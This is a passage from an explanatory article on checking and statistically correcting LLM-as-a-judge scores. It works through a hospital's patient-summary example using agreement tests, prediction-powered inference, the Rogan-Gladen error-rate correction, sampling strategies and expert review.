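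The test can also pass a poor judge when errors are rare. If all three radiographers fail the same 5 summaries out of 100, a judge that approves every summary loses on 5 and ties on 95, so it easily passes. Something similar happened on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, where experts gave the top score for consistency with the source 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed the test for consistency, although its ratings across all four qualities in the dataset correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare marks more weight, and advise testing each quality and each subject area separately.

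*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor test that needs less from each rater. Each item needs three human marks, but different people can mark different items. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, replaces one of the three marks on each with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the test can rule out a rise of more than 10% in disagreement (1 minus alpha). Because alpha corrects for chance, the judge that passes every summary would fail. In the example with five bad summaries, replacing one radiographer with that judge would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

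Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough. They tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed the test for restaurant reviews, but none did for persuasiveness. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge giving random marks sometimes passed when agreement was below 0.1.

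Both tests treat the group's shared view as the truth. If all three radiographers think the fasting rule is still six hours, when it is now four, a judge that applies the six-hour rule will score well. A judge that correctly applies the four-hour rule will score lower if only one of the radiographers knows about the change. In a simulation where a larger and a smaller group of raters held different views, judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated.

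A variant by Calderon and colleagues avoids this problem if the hospital has one radiographer whose knowledge is clearly current. Staff with less expertise mark the same summaries, and the test measures whether their marks or the judge's are closer to the radiographer's. Choosing weak staff would make the judge look good, so a study should describe the staff and publish their marks.

### Correcting the automated average

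A judge can pass such a test and still give an incorrect average score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to correct for this kind of error in scientific data generally. Applied here, the method estimates the judge's average error from the expert-rated sample and subtracts it from the average automated score.

In the hospital's case, the judge passes 90% of the 2,000 summaries that experts haven't rated. On the 200 they have rated, it passes 91% and they pass 84%, so it is seven points too generous. The corrected estimate is

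$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - (\bar{f}_{\text{rated}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{rated}}) = 90\% - (91\% - 84\%) = 83\%$$

where *f* is the judge's mark and *Y* is the experts'. This works however poor the judge is, provided that the rated summaries are a random sample. The judge doesn't even have to measure the same quality. It could score faithfulness while the experts mark accuracy, and the result would still estimate accuracy, because the correction includes every outdated rule that the experts notice. It can't include those that they miss.

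The standard error has one part for each set of summaries:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n}}$$

The judge's marks on the *N* = 2,000 unrated summaries have a variance of 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. On the *n* = 200 rated summaries, the difference *Y* − *f* is −1 when the judge wrongly passes a summary (9%), 1 when it wrongly fails one (2%), and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.11 − 0.07² = 0.105. The standard error of the combined estimate is therefore √(0.09/2,000 + 0.105/200), or 2.4 percentage points. The experts' 84% on its own has a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/200), or 2.6 points. The 95% intervals are about 78% to 88% with the judge and 79% to 89% without it.

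### Why 89% agreement saves so little

The judge's marks on 2,000 more summaries improved precision only as much as about 35 more expert ratings would have. The gain is small because most of the judge's agreement with the experts comes from summaries that both pass. The experts' figure is uncertain because a different random sample might contain more or fewer bad summaries. The judge can reduce that uncertainty only by detecting bad summaries, and it misses more than half of them.

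Correlation is therefore a better guide than agreement to how many expert ratings a judge can save. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, when there are many unrated items, the share of expert ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. The correlation here is 0.53, so the saving is at most about 28%. A judge that passed every summary would save nothing, despite its 84% agreement with the experts, because its marks would never vary.

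Reaching that limit requires a refinement called PPI++, which gives the automated scores less weight when the judge is weak. The best weight here is about 0.62, so the estimate becomes 84% + 0.62 × (90% − 91%), or 83.4%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The hospital would need about 270 expert ratings to get the same standard error without the judge.

Scoring more summaries automatically would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error of the basic method only from 2.4 to 2.3 points, because the uncertainty about the judge's average error would remain. A judge that made half as many errors of each kind would help much more, reducing the standard error to 1.8 points. The experts alone would need about 415 ratings to match that. The hospital might reach that precision by giving the judge the current manual, or by having it report how likely a summary is to be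 correct instead of only pass or fail.

The same method can estimate the difference between two versions of a system. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested it on machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* The 95% intervals from one judge model alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. Having people rate both systems on the same inputs was nearly always more efficient. The saving then depends on how well the judge's score differences match the experts', so a judge that helps measure one system can be useless for comparing two similar ones. With few expert ratings, the usual significance test can give too many false positives, and the researchers suggest a permutation test instead.

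### ARES, an early application to retrieval

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) was the first tool for evaluating retrieval-augmented systems to include this correction. It had a language model write questions and answers from a team's own documents, including deliberately wrong ones, and used them to train three small judges, for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. The judges then scored each system's output, and prediction-powered inference corrected the average scores using human labels. The researchers found that at least 150 human labels were necessary, and that using GPT-4's labels instead gave worse results.

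The ARES paper tests the method's rankings on nine artificial systems for each of six datasets, with known success rates from 70% to 90%. ARES ranked these systems more accurately than a ranking based on 150 human labels per system, and it used 78% fewer labels. On real systems, its 95% confidence intervals were 6 to 7 points wide on average and contained the true value more than 95% of the time. Judges trained on English questions about Wikipedia didn't transfer to very different material. Their rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.33 in a test of other languages and 0.28 on computer code.

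In *CCRS*, Muhamed (2025) considers the effort of training the judges and collecting labels a barrier to adoption. A team can now avoid the training by using a general-purpose judge, but it still needs the labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that fields such as medicine and law may require specialists to provide the labels.

The 78% saving also assumes that the judge's average error is the same for all nine systems, which usually isn't true. The saving came from using one set of 300 labels to correct every system's score, where separate samples would have required 1,350. The hospital's judge passes 98% of good summaries and 56% of bad ones. If it kept those rates for a worse system, with only 60% of summaries correct, it would pass 81% of that system's summaries. Subtracting the original seven-point correction would give 74%, which is 14 points too high.

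### Correcting for known error rates

A different correction handles this case. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge passes a share *p* of all summaries, passes a share *q*₁ of the correct ones and fails a share *q*₀ of the incorrect ones, the true share of correct summaries is

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

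For the worse system, this gives (0.81 + 0.44 − 1)/(0.44 + 0.98 − 1), or 60%, which is the correct value. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this method for judge models because it stays accurate when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

This method gives a much wider interval. For the hospital's original system, the formula gives 82%, with a standard error of about 4.8 points, nearly twice that from using the experts' ratings alone. The denominator, Youden's *J*, is only 0.41 here, and dividing by it magnifies the uncertainty in the numerator. The method also uses the experts' marks only to estimate the judge's error rates, and leaves out the 84% pass rate they gave directly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved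 that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method in large samples when the rated and unrated items come from the same population.

Lee and colleagues worked out when their method beats using the same expert labels alone. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers helps only if the true accuracy being estimated is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough to help. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

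The assumption of fixed error rates can also fail. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. Its *J* was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, so it could barely tell the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. When both models were given the same error rates, the comparison on biology favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The same could happen if the mistakes in the hospital's new version are more plausible than those in the old one. Fiedler advises measuring *J* separately for each system before sharing a correction, which uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

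Prediction-powered inference with a fresh random sample from each system is therefore the better choice for most hospitals. Error-rate correction is a fallback for when the pass rate has changed and new ratings aren't available. It needs a judge that is good at recognising bad summaries.

### Random or targeted samples

Sending experts the summaries that the judge failed is a sensible way to find and fix faults, since those summaries are the most likely to contain errors. But it biases the estimate of quality unless the calculation accounts for how the summaries were chosen.

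Suppose the hospital had chosen 100 summaries that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. With the error rates above, experts would pass about 90 of the first group and 22 of the second, or 56% overall, compared with the judge's 50%. Unadjusted prediction-powered inference would treat this six-point difference as evidence that the judge was too strict, and would raise the judge's overall pass rate from 90% to 96%.

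The hospital can avoid this by weighting each group by its true size. The judge passes 90% of all summaries, so the estimate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 22%, or 83%. But the standard error would be 2.7 points, slightly larger than for a simple random sample without the judge, because too few ratings went to the group with most of the summaries. The best split of 200 ratings would be about 173 to 27, close to what random sampling gives.

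Error-rate correction also allows targeting by whether a summary is actually correct. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot sample and then choose how many correct and incorrect examples to collect. For the hospital, their rule gives about 130 correct and 70 incorrect summaries, which would reduce the standard error from 4.8 to 4.1 points. However, it is hard to find 70 incorrect summaries before experts have read them. Planted errors could supply the missing examples, but only if the judge catches them as often as real ones.

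A hospital that wants both an estimate and a list of faults should use a random sample for the estimate, choose extra summaries freely to find faults, and keep the two sets separate.

### When to repeat the validation

What has changed determines which of the old expert marks are still useful.

If the hospital changes the judge model, its prompt or the scoring software, the experts' marks remain valid. The new judge can score the same 200 summaries, and the team can recalculate the judge's errors without more work from the experts. But if the team has tuned the prompt on those 200 summaries, it needs experts to mark new ones.

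New documents cause more trouble because they can also make the experts' marks out of date. A summary that correctly said four hours last year is wrong if the department has since changed the rule to three. The experts should recheck marks that depend on the changed rules and rate some summaries based on the new documents.

New types of question need their own sample. A judge tested on fasting and parking may fail on questions about pacemakers, and a random sample of all questions will contain few of a rare type. A new version of the summarising system also needs its own ratings, for the reason Fiedler found.

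Small checks detect only large changes. With 200 ratings, the hospital knows the judge's average error to within about 4.5 points, and with 50, to within about 9. Rating 20 random summaries every month would give 240 ratings over a year and reveal a slow drift that a single annual check might find too late.

### Should an expert read every high-stakes summary?

The corrected average of 83% means that about 340 of the 2,000 unrated summaries are wrong, but it doesn't identify them, so it doesn't help a patient who receives one. The judge would pass more than half of these wrong summaries. The Mayo Clinic team wanted a clinician to review every answer, even from its best system.

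The main argument against having experts read every summary is the time it takes. Physicians in *CQA-Eval* took four minutes per answer. At that rate, reading all 2,000 summaries would take about 133 hours, compared with 13 for a sample of 200. Patients would also have to wait for replies, and some would act without one. Reviewers who read hundreds of mostly correct summaries may start approving them without much thought, so full review could protect patients less than it appears to.

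These costs are a good reason not to review everything, but they don't justify letting the judge decide what is high-stakes, because the hospital can decide that from the question. Experts would read every reply about emergencies, insulin, allergies or implants before it goes out. For the rest, they would read the summaries that the judge failed and a random sample of those it passed. If a tenth of the 2,000 questions were high-stakes and the judge failed a tenth of the others, experts would read 200 high-stakes summaries, 180 failed ones and perhaps 100 from the random sample, which would take about 32 hours. Some wrong answers to low-stakes questions, such as those about parking, would get through, and the random sample would provide an estimate of how many.
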